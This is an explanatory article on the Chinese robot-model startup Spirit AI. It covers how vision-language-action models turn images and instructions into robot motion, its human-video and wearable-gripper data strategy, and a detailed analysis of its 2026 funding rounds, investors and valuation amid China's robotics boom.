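# Spirit AI's $280 million funding round and its plan to train robots on human video and wearable sensor data

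## Spirit AI and how its kind of robot model works

Spirit AI is a Chinese company that develops control software for robots. It works in embodied AI, which is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. Its main product is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into arm and hand movements. Its founders call this network the robot's brain. The company also makes a wheeled humanoid robot called Moz1 to run the network on. In February 2026, it announced $280 million in new funding.

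Han Fengtao and Gao Yang founded the company in January 2024, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Spirit AI bags unicorn tag with $290.5m round*, though Gao has put the start at around late 2023. Han, the chief executive, had been chief technology officer of Rokae Robotics, which makes industrial robots. Gao, the chief scientist, has a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, and is an assistant professor at Tsinghua University. Some sources place the headquarters in Hangzhou, but Spirit AI (2026) described itself as Beijing-based when it announced the funding, and a Reuters photograph in AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026) shows the headquarters in Beijing.

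Han set out the reasoning behind the company before it existed, in a 10,000-word essay he published in June 2023 while still at Rokae. The essay asked why robots sold so slowly after years of hype. According to KrASIA's *This startup thinks large models will finally make robots useful*, his answer was that robots are hard to use because they lack intelligence, and that large models could supply it. He had studied robot control, so he built mechanical arms, and he compares that first company to a hammer looking for nails. Gao reached the same conclusion through AI research. In KrASIA's *Entrepreneurship is like “playing a game,” says Spirit AI co-founder Gao Yang*, he said he had not believed in OpenAI's approach until GPT-3.5 came out, and that robots then looked like the obvious next step.

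Spirit AI works mainly on its model. In 2025 Han put the company's effort at roughly 80 percent model training and 20 percent hardware. It builds its own robots partly because software alone is hard to sell. Gao also argues that an arm too short to reach something is a problem for the AI and hardware teams together, which is why he wanted to "build an Apple, not an Android." Han expects the best training data eventually to come from the company's own robots at work in customers' buildings, data that a software supplier would never get to collect. Moz1 appeared in June 2025. Its successor for supermarkets, hotels and offices, Moz2, followed in July 2026, as Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026) reported.

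Morgan Stanley analysts quoted in The Star's *China’s humanoid robot makers pivot from ‘body’ to ‘brain’* also named robot models and physical-world data as the industry's main bottlenecks. But Han concedes that AI alone cannot solve some problems, including those with dexterous hands, battery life, force sensors and electronic skin.

### Why programmed robots struggle with soft things

A conventional industrial robot runs a program that an engineer wrote for one job. The engineer breaks the job into stages: find the part, choose a grip, approach, close the gripper, carry, release. For each stage, the engineer specifies where the gripper should be, and a calculation called inverse kinematics turns that position into angles for the arm's joints. A camera measurement or sensor reading triggers the next stage. In a simpler method called playback, someone guides the arm through the motion once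 and the robot repeats the recording.

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) discusses rule-based programs and replayed motions as ways of gathering robot data, but the weaknesses it describes also apply on a production line. A rule-based program relies on its author's assumptions, so it handles unanticipated situations badly. A replayed motion can fail if the object has moved or meets the gripper differently.

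A car plant can program a robot to handle door panels because a fixture holds every panel in the same spot. The panels are also rigid, so six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, specify exactly where each one is, and a camera can measure them. Six numbers can't describe a crumpled shirt or a loose cable. Each grip changes the shape, and the shape determines where the next grip should go. An engineer would have to write rules for more configurations than anyone could list. Gao says for this reason that clothing "can't be programmed in advance," and Han recalls from time at Rokae that factories and laundries wanted clothes folded but industrial robots could not do it.

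### One command, step by step

Spirit AI's alternative is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a model as

π(A | o), where o = (I, ℓ, q) and A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H).

I stands for the camera images, ℓ for the instruction, and q for the robot's own state, such as its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. A is a sequence of the next H movement commands. The network π assigns a probability to each possible sequence, given the observation o, and the robot carries out one sequence drawn from that distribution.

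When a robot is told to "put the cup in the box," its cameras photograph the table. The network divides the photographs into small patches and converts each patch, and each piece of the instruction, into a list of numbers. The larger part of the VLA is a vision-language model, usually one that others have already trained on images and text from the web. It combines the lists, linking "cup" to the patches that show the cup and "box" to those that show the box. The model learned to make these links from captioned pictures in that earlier training, without anyone writing a rule for cups, and it can also make them for things that appear in no robot recording. When Physical Intelligence, an American competitor, tested what each kind of data contributed to its model π0.5, web data helped mainly with objects that the robot data lacked.

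This stage produces a numerical summary of the scene, which motors can't use directly. A second component, the action head, turns the summary into motor commands. The first VLA, RT-2 in 2023, produced movements as text tokens, much as a chatbot produces words. Most leading systems now use a method called flow matching, in which the action head starts with random numbers and adjusts them over several passes until they become commands for a smooth motion.

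Engineers call the resulting run of commands an action chunk. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 25 lasts half a second, which might bring the gripper part of the way to the cup. Then the cameras take new pictures and the calculation runs again. Later chunks close the gripper, lift the cup, carry it over the box and release it. Unlike simple playback, this process can adjust if somebody slides the cup to the left. The next pictures show the new position, and the next chunk moves the gripper toward it if the training was good enough.

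Predicting movements in chunks, rather than one at a time, is a compromise. It keeps small errors from building up and gives a large network time to compute. Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, takes 73 milliseconds per chunk on a desktop graphics card. But the robot gets no new images during a chunk, and in the simplest set-ups it also stands still between chunks while the computer calculates the next one. Newer systems calculate the next chunk while the current one is running.

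Most VLAs also keep no memory. Halfway through the task, the model has no record that the robot has already picked up the cup, so it has to rely on the image of a cup in a closed gripper, which is usually enough for a task this simple. Longer instructions are harder. Gao gives the example of "put the phone in the drawer," which involves picking up the phone, opening the drawer, putting the phone in and closing the drawer. He says most VLAs cannot break that instruction into steps. According to Gao, OneTwoVLA, a research model that the company built into its products, can work out the steps first when a command calls for it and skip the planning when the command is simple.

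Spirit AI does all this "end to end," with one network going from images to movements instead of separate programs for perception, planning and control. Han wanted the whole network under ten billion parameters because it has to run on the limited computer inside a robot. That may be a tight constraint. Kadam and Parsa found none of the main VLAs running in full on an embedded robot computer. Wherever developers named the hardware, the main model ran on a desktop or data-center processor.

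### Training, and the two ways to score it

A model learns to move a gripper to a cup through training, and the basic method is imitation. Each recording of a demonstration contains the camera images, the instruction and the demonstrator's movement at each moment. The model receives the images and the instruction and predicts the movement. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the recording and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over the whole dataset, often many times.

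Developers train these models in stages, starting with pre-training on a large general dataset and then fine-tuning on a smaller one for a particular task or robot. Pre-training for π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, while researchers have taught robots single delicate skills with 50 demonstrations. Han compares the two stages to learning to swim, first by watching videos and then with a coach in the water. In the method he described in 2025, Spirit AI used videos from sites such as YouTube for pre-training and data from people steering its own robots for fine-tuning. A third stage, reinforcement learning, let the robot improve through its own attempts.

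There are two common ways to tell whether the training worked, and they can give different results. The first, validation loss, is the model's prediction error on recordings that its developers kept out of training. Measuring it requires no robot, and it is precise enough to reveal small improvements, so it is convenient for fitting a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. But it is an imperfect guide to whether the robot will get the cup into the box. If the demonstrator reached for the cup from the left and the model predicts an equally good reach from the right, validation loss counts that as an error. A model can also predict nearly the whole movement correctly but get the instant when the gripper closes wrong, so that its average error is low even though the robot drops the cup.

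Success rate, the share of attempts in which a robot completes the whole task, measures what a customer would care about, but it is slow to collect and noisy. A robot whose true rate is 80 percent will often score anywhere from 70 to 90 percent over 20 attempts, so a ten-point gap between two models in a test of that size means very little. Success rates also fall quickly as tasks get longer. If each of the four steps in Gao's drawer example works 95 percent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole task works about 81 percent of the time.

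A robot model's success rate depends on the test conditions. Kadam and Parsa report that the models OpenVLA and π0 both scored above 90 percent on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, but fell to zero when researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. AsiaOne reports that Spirit AI's own figure is 90 percent for simple tasks in structured living-room environments, so it may not hold for harder tasks or less orderly rooms.

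### Why robot data is scarce, and where it comes from

Chatbots learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. There was no similar supply of joint angles and gripper forces, so almost all robot data has had to be recorded deliberately. The 10,000 hours of data behind π0 equal about fourteen months of one robot working around the clock. Open X-Embodiment, the dataset that much academic work relies on, passed a million robot trajectories by pooling recordings from 21 institutions. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) points out that robot datasets still cover only a small fraction of the objects, places and kinds of interaction in the real world.

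Developers draw on four main sources to fill the gap, and each lacks something that another has.

Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records, gives the most usable data. The operator may move a pair of small "leader" arms that the robot copies, or hold virtual-reality controllers. The recording contains the robot's own camera images, joint positions and commands, so the same robot can repeat the movements. But such data is scarce. *HumanScale* (2026) notes that each hour requires a robot, a control rig, a trained operator, a staged scene and maintenance. Even the low-cost ALOHA station costs about $20,000. The data is also less useful for robots with different hardware. Han considers other companies' recordings useful for pre-training but not for fine-tuning, because their sensors and specifications differ from his, and a company that redesigns its own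 robot has the same problem with its old recordings.

Internet video, by contrast, is far more plentiful than anyone can use, and it shows all sorts of kitchens, workshops and hands. In the summer of 2025, Gao said that it made up over 95 percent of Spirit AI's training data and improved generalization to unfamiliar objects by 60 to 80 percent, though he did not describe the test behind that figure. But a video of someone putting a cup in a box contains no commands that a robot could execute. It does not show how hard the fingers press, and the camera is rarely where a robot's camera would be. Researchers have to infer the missing movements. One way is to train a network to summarize what changed from one frame to the next, and a second, smaller network to translate that summary into robot commands.

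Recording people who wear cameras or sensors falls in between. No robot is present, so collection can move into homes and factories, and the sensors can measure hand movements that researchers would have to guess from ordinary video. In a similar method, a person uses a handheld gripper in place of their fingers, so the recorded motion already resembles a robot's. Ye and colleagues point out that without a robot, the recordings contain no robot joint positions, and someone still has to convert the human motion into motion that a particular machine can perform. A person's wrist can bend in ways that the robot's cannot, and a two-finger gripper can't do most of what a thumb does. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) adds that most video from a wearer's point of view still doesn't include actions that a robot can execute.

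Simulation produces robot movements in software, thousands at a time, with perfect records of every position and contact. NVIDIA used 780,000 simulated trajectories for its humanoid model GR00T N1. But the simulated physics is only approximate, and it is least accurate for deformable objects, where Spirit AI most needs accuracy. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) notes that simulating such objects accurately is very slow, which defeats the purpose of simulating. Han said in 2025 that his company used simulation in pre-training for grasping rigid objects but found it inadequate for cloth. In September 2026, Gao told Reuters that the company relied overwhelmingly on real-world data, and he gave flexible electric cables as an example of what simulators still get wrong.

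Spirit AI's position on these sources has changed. In the summer of 2025, Gao thought large-scale data collection made little sense because robot hardware was changing so fast that the recordings would soon lose their value. Half a year later, the company was promoting a very large collection of its own, much of it from wearable devices. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gao objected to data tied to a robot's body, and data from people wearing sensors doesn't depend on a robot's design.

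### The claim

Spirit AI's current approach is distinctive for the varied human activity it wants to record. At other Chinese training centers, AsiaOne reports, an operator may repeat a movement more than 50 times to get one "clean" example with the required precision. Gao says that Spirit AI's models improved faster on "dirty data" with a wider range of motions. In the funding announcement, he said, "Dirty data is the key to scaling VLA models."

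There is some precedent for valuing variety this highly. The developers of RT-1, a robot model from 2022, found that the diversity of their data mattered more than its volume, although all of that data came from robots of a single type. Spirit AI makes a much bigger claim, that enough recordings of people doing varied, unscripted tasks, mostly with no robot present, can teach a model to control robots in general. Parts of that claim could be true without the rest. Human recordings might transfer to robots only after heavy correction with teleoperated data, or unscripted recordings might beat scripted ones at small scale and lose the advantage later. A model could also keep improving with every added hour of data and still level off well before it can make a robot do whatever someone asks.

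## The $280 million round and the market it was raised in

The $280 million came from two consecutive funding rounds that Spirit AI announced together. On February 24, 2026, the company announced in China that it had raised nearly 2 billion yuan. Its English release, with the dollar figure, followed a day later. The rounds put the company's value above 10 billion yuan, or close to $1.5 billion, two years after its founding.

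A startup's valuation is the price per share that new investors agree to pay, multiplied by the total number of shares, old and new. If the February investors paid a price that valued Spirit AI at a little over 10 billion yuan, their money bought somewhat less than a fifth of the company. The valuation is therefore based on what a few buyers would pay for a minority of the shares.

### Three dollar figures for one sum

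English-language coverage gives three figures for the round: $280 million from Spirit AI, $290 million in Caixin's *China's Spirit AI Valued at Over 10 Billion Yuan* (2026), and $290.5 million from DealStreetAsia. The two higher figures are conversions from yuan. DealStreetAsia's article also converts another deal's 1 billion yuan to $145.3 million, a rate of about 6.88 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, $290.5 million is almost exactly 2 billion yuan, but Spirit AI had raised *nearly* 2 billion. DealStreetAsia converted a rounded figure as if it were exact, which makes $290.5 million look more precise than it is.

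At the same rate, the company's $280 million comes to about 1.93 billion yuan, which fits "nearly 2 billion." The company knew how much it had received, so its figure is probably the closest of the three. But its staff may have converted a round 2 billion yuan at an older rate of about 7.14, in which case the fit is a coincidence. Either way, the figures differ by less than 4 percent.

### Old shareholders and new ones

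Zhang and Xing, in *Spirit AI Secures Nearly CNY 2 Billion in Funding*, give the fullest list of investors. The best-known new investors are YF Capital, which Jack Ma of Alibaba co-founded; HongShan, formerly Sequoia China; and Ge Weidong's Chaos Investment. Industrial money came from Synstellation Capital, Minghui Zhiyuan and the venture arm of the electronics maker TCL, and state money came from the Chongqing Industrial Investment fund and Hangzhou Finance and Investment Group. Houxue Capital and the 360 Fund, which belongs to a Chinese security-software company, also invested.

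Nine existing shareholders bought more shares: Shunwei Capital, Prosperity7, Fortune Capital, Boray Capital, HighLight Capital, Huatai Zijin, Oriental Jiafu, Fibonacci Capital and GF Xinde. DealStreetAsia's shorter list matches this one where they overlap. Securities Times (证券时报) notices about the company's registration, including *千寻智能完成股改*, also support part of the list. In April 2026, the 360 Fund's partnership and a Chongqing investment fund appeared in the register as new shareholders.

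But Internet Info Agency (2026) also puts CATL, JD.com, Huawei and Xiaomi among the February investors. CATL, the world's largest battery manufacturer, and JD.com, a giant online retailer, both use Spirit AI's robots, so it matters whether they invested at the February price. Zhang and Xing name the same four companies, but list them as industrial shareholders, separately from the February investors.

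Older records support Zhang and Xing on two of the four, JD.com and CATL. JD.com led a round in July 2025, and a one-page sheet that Spirit AI prepared for investors in October 2025 lists both companies as shareholders. They may have bought more in February, but there is little evidence that they did.

The other two, Xiaomi and Huawei, are harder to trace. "Xiaomi" may stand for Shunwei Capital, the venture firm of Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun. *3个月完成45亿融资！千寻智能具身基座模型超越英伟达* (2026), reposted by the Chinese trade site RFID世界网, lists the main investors in each round since 2024, and Huawei isn't among them. It also shows a second link to CATL. Li Ping, CATL's co-founder and vice chairman, set up Boray Capital, which invested in Spirit AI in its first year.

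### What the money was for

Spirit AI said in its English release that the money would "scale the deployment of general-purpose embodied models." Chinese accounts instead emphasized developing the models and systems for gathering real-world data. None of the February announcements breaks down the sum by use.

Spirit AI's plan changed quickly. In its October 2025 investor sheet, the company sought about $100 million to develop its next robot AI system and a "more universal" generation of hardware, and didn't mention data collection. Four months later, it had raised nearly three times as much and named data as one of the two main uses for the money. This fits the change in Gao's public position on large-scale collection over the same months, as well as the company's plan to go from 200,000 hours of recordings to a million within the year.

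For the next big round, in June 2026, Han told the National Business Daily that the company would divide the money about equally between training models, building up data, and hiring and developing staff, with around 500 million yuan for each. The interview appears in 虎嗅网's *3个月狂揽近50亿元，马云、雷军都投了* (2026). The company's statement that day listed models, a global data infrastructure and commercial rollout. Han's split leaves out rollout and seems closer to how the company behaves, given its focus on the model.

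### From $450 million to 20 billion yuan

The February rounds came midway through a rapid series of funding rounds. The amounts below come from the RFID世界网 history and *打破行业融资速度记录，具身黑马踩中物理AI狂热*, a July 2026 analysis on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体).

| Date | Round | Amount (yuan) | Leading or best-known investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Seed and angel | Nearly 200 million | Shunwei, HighLight, Fortune, Boray |
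| March 2025 | Pre-A | 528 million | Prosperity7 (lead) |
| July 2025 | Pre-A+ | Nearly 600 million | JD.com (lead) |
| February 2026 | Two rounds | Nearly 2 billion | YF Capital, HongShan, Chaos |
| April 2026 | One round | 1 billion | Shunwei and YF Capital (leads) |
| June 2026 | A+ | 1.5 billion | Dollar funds, industrial and state investors |

Prosperity7 belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco. The investor sheet put Spirit AI's value at about $450 million in May 2025, so its valuation had more than tripled by February. It then doubled, reaching 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) in September, according to Reuters' *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027* (2026).

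It isn't certain when the valuation doubled for the second time. RFID世界网 says it doubled with the 1 billion yuan round, which would mean within about six weeks of the February announcement. But RFID世界网 dates that round to March, while other accounts say April, so the details of its account need some caution. In July, 钛媒体 reported only that the valuation was said to be close to 20 billion. If the spring figure is right, the valuation hardly changed from spring to September, even though investors added another 1.5 billion yuan in June.

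Little had changed at the company during those six weeks to explain a doubling. A Caixin article reprinted by Global Neighbours mentions a March agreement to put coffee-making robots in JD.com's stores. In it, Gao stressed that robots still generalized poorly and were expensive to adapt to new uses.

The June announcement also said that Spirit AI had raised nearly 5 billion yuan in four rounds over three months. The number of rounds is right, and three months is close to the actual period of just over 14 weeks, from February 24 to June 3. The total is too high. The announced amounts of nearly 2 billion, 1 billion and 1.5 billion yuan add up to a little under 4.5 billion, and both 钛媒体 and RFID世界网 use 4.5 billion. Either the company counted money that it had not announced separately, or someone rounded the total up.

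The September total, by contrast, looks too low. Reuters reported that the company had raised over $670 million since its founding, but the rounds in the table add up to about 5.8 billion yuan, or roughly $840 million at the exchange rate Reuters used for the valuation. At that rate, $670 million is about 4.6 billion yuan, very close to what the company raised in 2026 alone. The 2026 total was most likely mistaken for the total since founding. "Over $670 million" is still true, but 钛媒体's estimate of about 6 billion yuan is a better guide to the total.

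### A market with money for many companies

At least six of Spirit AI's Chinese competitors in embodied AI also raised more than $100 million each in February 2026, according to DealStreetAsia. They included LimX Dynamics with $200 million, Galaxea AI with 1 billion yuan and Linkerbot with nearly 1.5 billion yuan. Spirit AI's total was larger than any of the deals DealStreetAsia named, although it came from two rounds.

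The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, counted more than 73.5 billion yuan of investment in the sector across some 740 deals in 2025. Investment in the first half of 2026 may have already exceeded that total. The research firm ITjuzi counted 93.5 billion yuan in 322 deals in those six months, five times as much as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026).

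Other counts are much lower. 钛媒体 reports a little over 46 billion yuan in 288 deals for the same half-year. The two sources count a similar number of deals, so most of the gap must come from the amounts they assign to those deals, or from a few very large deals that only one of them includes. Spirit AI's 4.5 billion yuan is about 5 percent of the higher total and 10 percent of the lower one. The average deal was 290 million yuan based on the higher total and 160 million based on the lower one, up from about 100 million in 2025. By 钛媒体's count, five companies raised 37 percent of the money.

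By then, falling hardware prices had given investors a reason to prefer software. Tian Feng, a technology analyst, told the National Business Daily that most of the main components of humanoid robots had fallen in price by more than half since 2023. The price of a harmonic reducer, the gear unit in a robot's joint, fell from 3,000–5,000 yuan to 1,500–2,000 yuan. Cheaper parts help a robot maker sell more machines, but they help its competitors just as much. Dermot McGrath of the Shanghai consultancy ZenGen Labs told Reuters that robot makers had concluded their margin would come from "the brain" rather than the hardware.

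Spirit AI's valuation was typical of the leading companies in this group. In June 2026, X Square Robot (2026), another developer of robot models, announced a valuation above 20 billion yuan. Gasgoo's *Seeds* (2026) reported that AI² Robotics also passed a valuation of 20 billion yuan that month, with a round of nearly 5 billion yuan, more than Spirit AI had raised all year. Galbot, which also concentrates on the robot's brain, had closed several large rounds.

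Companies that sell robots in volume had higher valuations. Agibot, which had made its 10,000th robot by the end of March, was close in October to a new round that would value it at about 50 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *Robot maker AGIBOT nears new funding round at RMB 50 billion valuation* (2026). That is about 48 times its 2025 revenue of 1.05 billion yuan. Spirit AI gave no revenue figure with any of its rounds, so we can't calculate the same ratio for it.

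China's economic planning agency warned of a bubble in the industry in November 2025, three months before Spirit AI's announcement. If ITjuzi's count is roughly right, the warning did not deter investors. Interest also spread to the stock market. In May 2026, Huajin Capital, a listed company, clarified that it had no strategic partnership with Spirit AI and that a fund under one of its subsidiaries had made only a small investment.

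### Unitree goes public

Private investors gain little from a high valuation until they can sell their shares. In August 2026, Unitree Robotics, the Hangzhou company whose running and dancing humanoids are the best known in China, became the first humanoid robot maker to list on a mainland Chinese exchange. Its listing showed how much the public might pay for shares in such a company.

Unitree sold about 40 million new shares, a tenth of the company, at 150.8 yuan each. Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026) puts that price at 219 times earnings, which was already extremely high for a manufacturer. On August 19, the first day of trading, the shares opened at 1,100 yuan and closed at 845. *Unitree's shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China's hard-tech path* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the company's value at the close as 341.8 billion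 yuan, or $50.7 billion. The closing price was more than 1,200 times earnings. In June 2025, private investors had valued the company at 12.7 billion yuan.

On its first day of trading, Unitree lost about 103 billion yuan of market value between the open and the close, five times what Spirit AI was worth. The company had sold only a tenth of its shares, so a fairly small amount of trading set the price for all of them. Nearly 9.8 million accounts had applied to buy shares.

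Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, about a third of the world market by its own count, and took in 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 49 percent from a year earlier. Spirit AI has no comparable business, so its investors can't simply apply Unitree's multiple to it. But Unitree's listing made a profitable exit easier to imagine for shareholders in Chinese robot companies.

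Spirit AI may be preparing to go public. In early July, it converted from a limited-liability company into a joint-stock company, the legal form required to list on a mainland exchange. In September, Gao declined to discuss any plans for an offering with Reuters. Converting doesn't commit a company to listing, and the company may not control the timing. An investor told the magazine Caijing that Agibot's new funding round would probably push its Hong Kong listing past the end of 2026, because the rules require 120 days between the last private financing and the listing.

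The listing also made Unitree a stronger competitor to Spirit AI. Unitree raised about 6.1 billion yuan in the offering, more than Spirit AI's announced rounds since 2024 combined, and the first use it named for the money was developing robot models.

### The American import ban

On July 28, three weeks before Unitree's listing, the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots on national security grounds. It said the machines posed cybersecurity risks and that production abroad left American supply chains exposed. China has about 85 percent of the world market for humanoids, so the ban falls mostly on its companies, which lost access to an important foreign market. Chan (2026), in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, notes that the ban applies to "new versions."

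It isn't clear whether the US ban covers Spirit AI's robots. Hürriyet Daily News' *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* describes the banned robots as ones that stand on two or four legs and imitate how people and animals walk. Moz1 moves on wheels, but the company calls it a humanoid, and regulators might well do the same. If they did, July's Moz2 would be the kind of new version the ban covers.

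Spirit AI could try to sell only its software, to run on other companies' robots. It has said it wants one model to work on many brands of hardware. But selling only software might not get around American restrictions for long. Washington was also considering controls on the use of Chinese open-source AI models, according to Chan, and Spirit AI's best-known model is open source.

None of this threatens the company's current work, which is in China, but it matters more for the future growth that investors are paying for. Zhang and Xing write of "global large-scale replication" of the production line at CATL, and the October 2025 investor sheet lists the cost of labor in developed countries as part of the problem robots will solve. Robots save the most money where wages are high, and the United States is the largest high-wage economy.

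Chinese robot makers can still sell to the rest of the world for now. Yicai Global's *Strong Overseas Demand Drives Chinese Robot Makers to Expand Abroad* reports that they are targeting Europe, East Asia and Southeast Asia, and that one of them, Unbounded Dynamics, had already shipped robots to France. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Associated Press that the ban removed an important future market but would not slow China's humanoid industry much, because of its manufacturing base at home and its other export markets. That seems right for Spirit AI in the short run, since it has tens of robots in use and is far from running out of customers in China.

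### What investors were paying for

An investor can pay a high price for a company that will probably fail. Suppose that Spirit AI will eventually be worth either 342 billion yuan, as Unitree was at its first close, or nothing. If p is the chance of success, the company is worth p × 342 billion yuan today, ignoring the years of waiting and any new shares it issues. Setting that equal to the September valuation of 20 billion yuan gives p ≈ 0.06, so an investor could pay that price while believing that the company had a 94 percent chance of ending up worthless.

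The company encourages this kind of reasoning. In its investor sheet, it predicted that a tenth of homes would have an intelligent robot in 15 to 20 years, and it valued that market at around $5 trillion. Han has said that he wants to sell at least 100,000 robots a year before the technology giants seriously enter the field. Manufacturers worldwide shipped around 15,000 humanoids in 2025. Because the potential market is so large, small changes in the company's estimated chance of winning it change the valuation by billions of yuan, and nobody can estimate that chance very well.

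The valuations also don't differ by training method. X Square Robot reached the same 20 billion yuan valuation within months of Spirit AI, and it advertises "high-quality" data that its system cleans, labels and checks. The contrast with Spirit AI's dirty data may be partly marketing, since any developer has to filter its recordings somehow. Still, if investors had strong views about dirty data, the two valuations would probably differ at least somewhat. HongShan invested in both companies, so it is betting that somebody will build a valuable robot brain and doesn't need to know whose data will work.

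钛媒体 quotes Han comparing embodied AI in 2026 to large language models in 2023. He said a company that couldn't raise a lot of money would fail to build a leading model and lose its chance to compete. If he is right, each round improves a company's prospects by paying for more data and computing power, and investors have reason to back whichever company other investors are backing. The company's valuation can then rise without any new evidence about its method.

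The best argument for taking the price seriously is that some of the buyers knew the company well. Nine existing shareholders put in more money in February, and Shunwei, an investor since 2024, co-led the April round. They may have seen internal test results that outsiders have not, and they could have kept their old shares without buying more, so their investment is better evidence than a newcomer's. But a higher price also raises the paper value of the shares that existing investors already hold. If the spring valuation of 20 billion is right, YF Capital bought in at about half that price in February, then helped set the new price a few weeks later.

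A private company's valuation is also slow to reflect bad news, because its shares don't trade daily. In mid-June, the organizers of a public robot test withdrew the first-place result that Spirit AI had announced along with its June round. In July, 钛媒体 reported that Xie Junyuan, who had led the company's model research, was said to have left in April after about a year. Guo Junliang, formerly of Microsoft Research Asia, took over. Neither event is necessarily serious, but an investor would want to consider both. The company's reported value in September was still 20 billion yuan.

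### Customers who own shares

A paying customer is normally better evidence than an investor, because a customer needs the product to work now. Spirit AI's two most prominent customers are also shareholders. The October 2025 investor sheet cites CATL both as proof that the company's models were in use and as a notable investor. JD.com led the July 2025 round, and 钛媒体's *千寻智能变更为股份公司*, a July 2026 notice, lists a JD.com technology subsidiary among the registered shareholders.

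If a customer owns 5 percent of Spirit AI, it gains 500 million yuan on paper when the company's value rises from 10 to 20 billion yuan. That is probably far more than a trial of a few robots would cost. If the trial makes the company look more valuable to other investors, the customer recovers some or all of that cost through its shares, whether or not the robots save any labor. This needn't be improper, and CATL and JD.com may not have it in mind, but their pilots would be stronger evidence of demand if the two companies held no shares.

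Large manufacturers and retailers also buy into startups for reasons that have little to do with the share price. They may want early access to a technology, some influence over what it can do, or protection in case a competitor gets it first. JD.com could think Spirit AI overpriced and still find a stake worthwhile. Tian Feng sees such investors as a sign that the industry is moving from demonstrations to practical use, since they want robots in their own warehouses, factories and shops. He expects the leading companies to face pressure in 2026 and 2027 to deliver robots in quantity instead of raising more money.

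The overlap helps outsiders judge the company. CATL and JD.com see the robots fail as well as succeed and have good reason to want them to do well, so their reluctance to buy in quantity would be stronger evidence than a favorable pilot. In June 2026, the National Business Daily found that Spirit AI's work with industrial customers still consisted mainly of showcase pilots, without large regular orders. Gao had told Caixin that the robots' high cost was limiting CATL to a few units.

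Orders from companies that don't own shares in Spirit AI would be more convincing. In the spring, Spirit AI signed cooperation agreements with Bosch's Chinese business and with Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and drive components. Neither appears on the published lists of Spirit AI's main investors. Both agreements cover data collection, the use of robots in industry, and robot components. Bosch and Schaeffler make such components, so either could end up selling more to Spirit AI than it buys.

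## How the company collects human video and wearable sensor data

Spirit AI's data sources include downloaded video and about 1,000 contractors who record themselves doing tasks in homes and on production lines. Han sorts the data into what he calls a data pyramid. China Money Network (2026) lists its parts as internet video, real-world interaction data and reinforcement-learning data. Data higher up the pyramid is scarcer and generally costs more per hour, but it is closer to what the robot will have to do.

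### What each layer teaches

Suppose a robot has to take a can of cola from the back of a crowded fridge. Internet video, at the bottom of the pyramid, can teach its model that fridge doors swing outward and that people move the milk before they reach for the can behind it. The model can't learn from video alone how to make an arm do these things. Zhang and Xing quote Gao as saying that the company avoids training the model to predict every frame of these videos because that takes too much computing power.

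The middle layer of the pyramid teaches how far to reach in, at what angle, and when to close the grip. Guo Junliang, who leads pre-training at Spirit AI, said at an August 2026 panel that this layer consists of demonstrations people record with handheld grippers (虎嗅, *拆解具身的100万小时*, 2026).

Guo puts data from real robots at the top, including data from robots already working for customers. Spirit AI uses it for reinforcement learning and other late-stage training. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. This can teach the model things that no human recording contains, such as how far the robot's own arm overshoots or what to do after its elbow knocks something over.

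### From a hand movement to a robot command

The handheld devices follow the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a design that researchers at Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute published in 2024. In the original design, a person does a task with a two-fingered plastic gripper and squeezes a trigger to close it. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that Spirit AI collects data with UMI devices it developed itself.

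A wide-angle camera sits on the gripper just behind the fingers. The robot carries the same kind of camera in the same place on its own arm, so the training images look much like what it will see. The person's body stays mostly out of view.

Software then works out the gripper's position and orientation in every frame. It tracks fixed points in the video, such as the corner of a table, and calculates the camera's movement from how they shift. A motion sensor in the camera measures acceleration and rotation, which helps when the picture blurs. Printed markers on the fingers let the same camera measure the gap between the two fingers, so the recording also shows when the person closed the gripper and how far.

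These positions are still in the coordinates of somebody's kitchen. To make them useful to a robot, the software keeps only the movement from one moment to a later one. If the matrix G(t) describes the gripper's position and orientation at time t, the movement over the next k frames is

D = G(t)⁻¹ G(t+k).

D might be a movement of 12 centimeters forward and 3 centimeters down, with a tilt of ten degrees, measured from where the gripper was at time t. If the robot's own gripper is now at R, its target is R × D, and inverse kinematics turns that target into joint angles. The calculation doesn't depend on where the kitchen is or how tall the person is. Developers also have to correct for delays in the camera and the robot, and discard movements that the robot's arm can't make.

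Spirit AI calls its handheld system uDAS. According to 新浪科技's *刚刚，具身Scaling Law被改写！500小时跑赢5000小时* (2026), it locates the gripper to within 1 millimeter, and when Moz1 replays a recorded path, the error stays below 2 millimeters. The company also converts data from different robots into a common format, so the same gripper movement has the same values on every machine. If the company's own accuracy figures hold outside the laboratory, they are easily good enough for handling cups and towels. Many plugs and sockets allow less than a millimeter of error, so the robot would have to correct its aim as it inserts a plug.

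### What the recording leaves out

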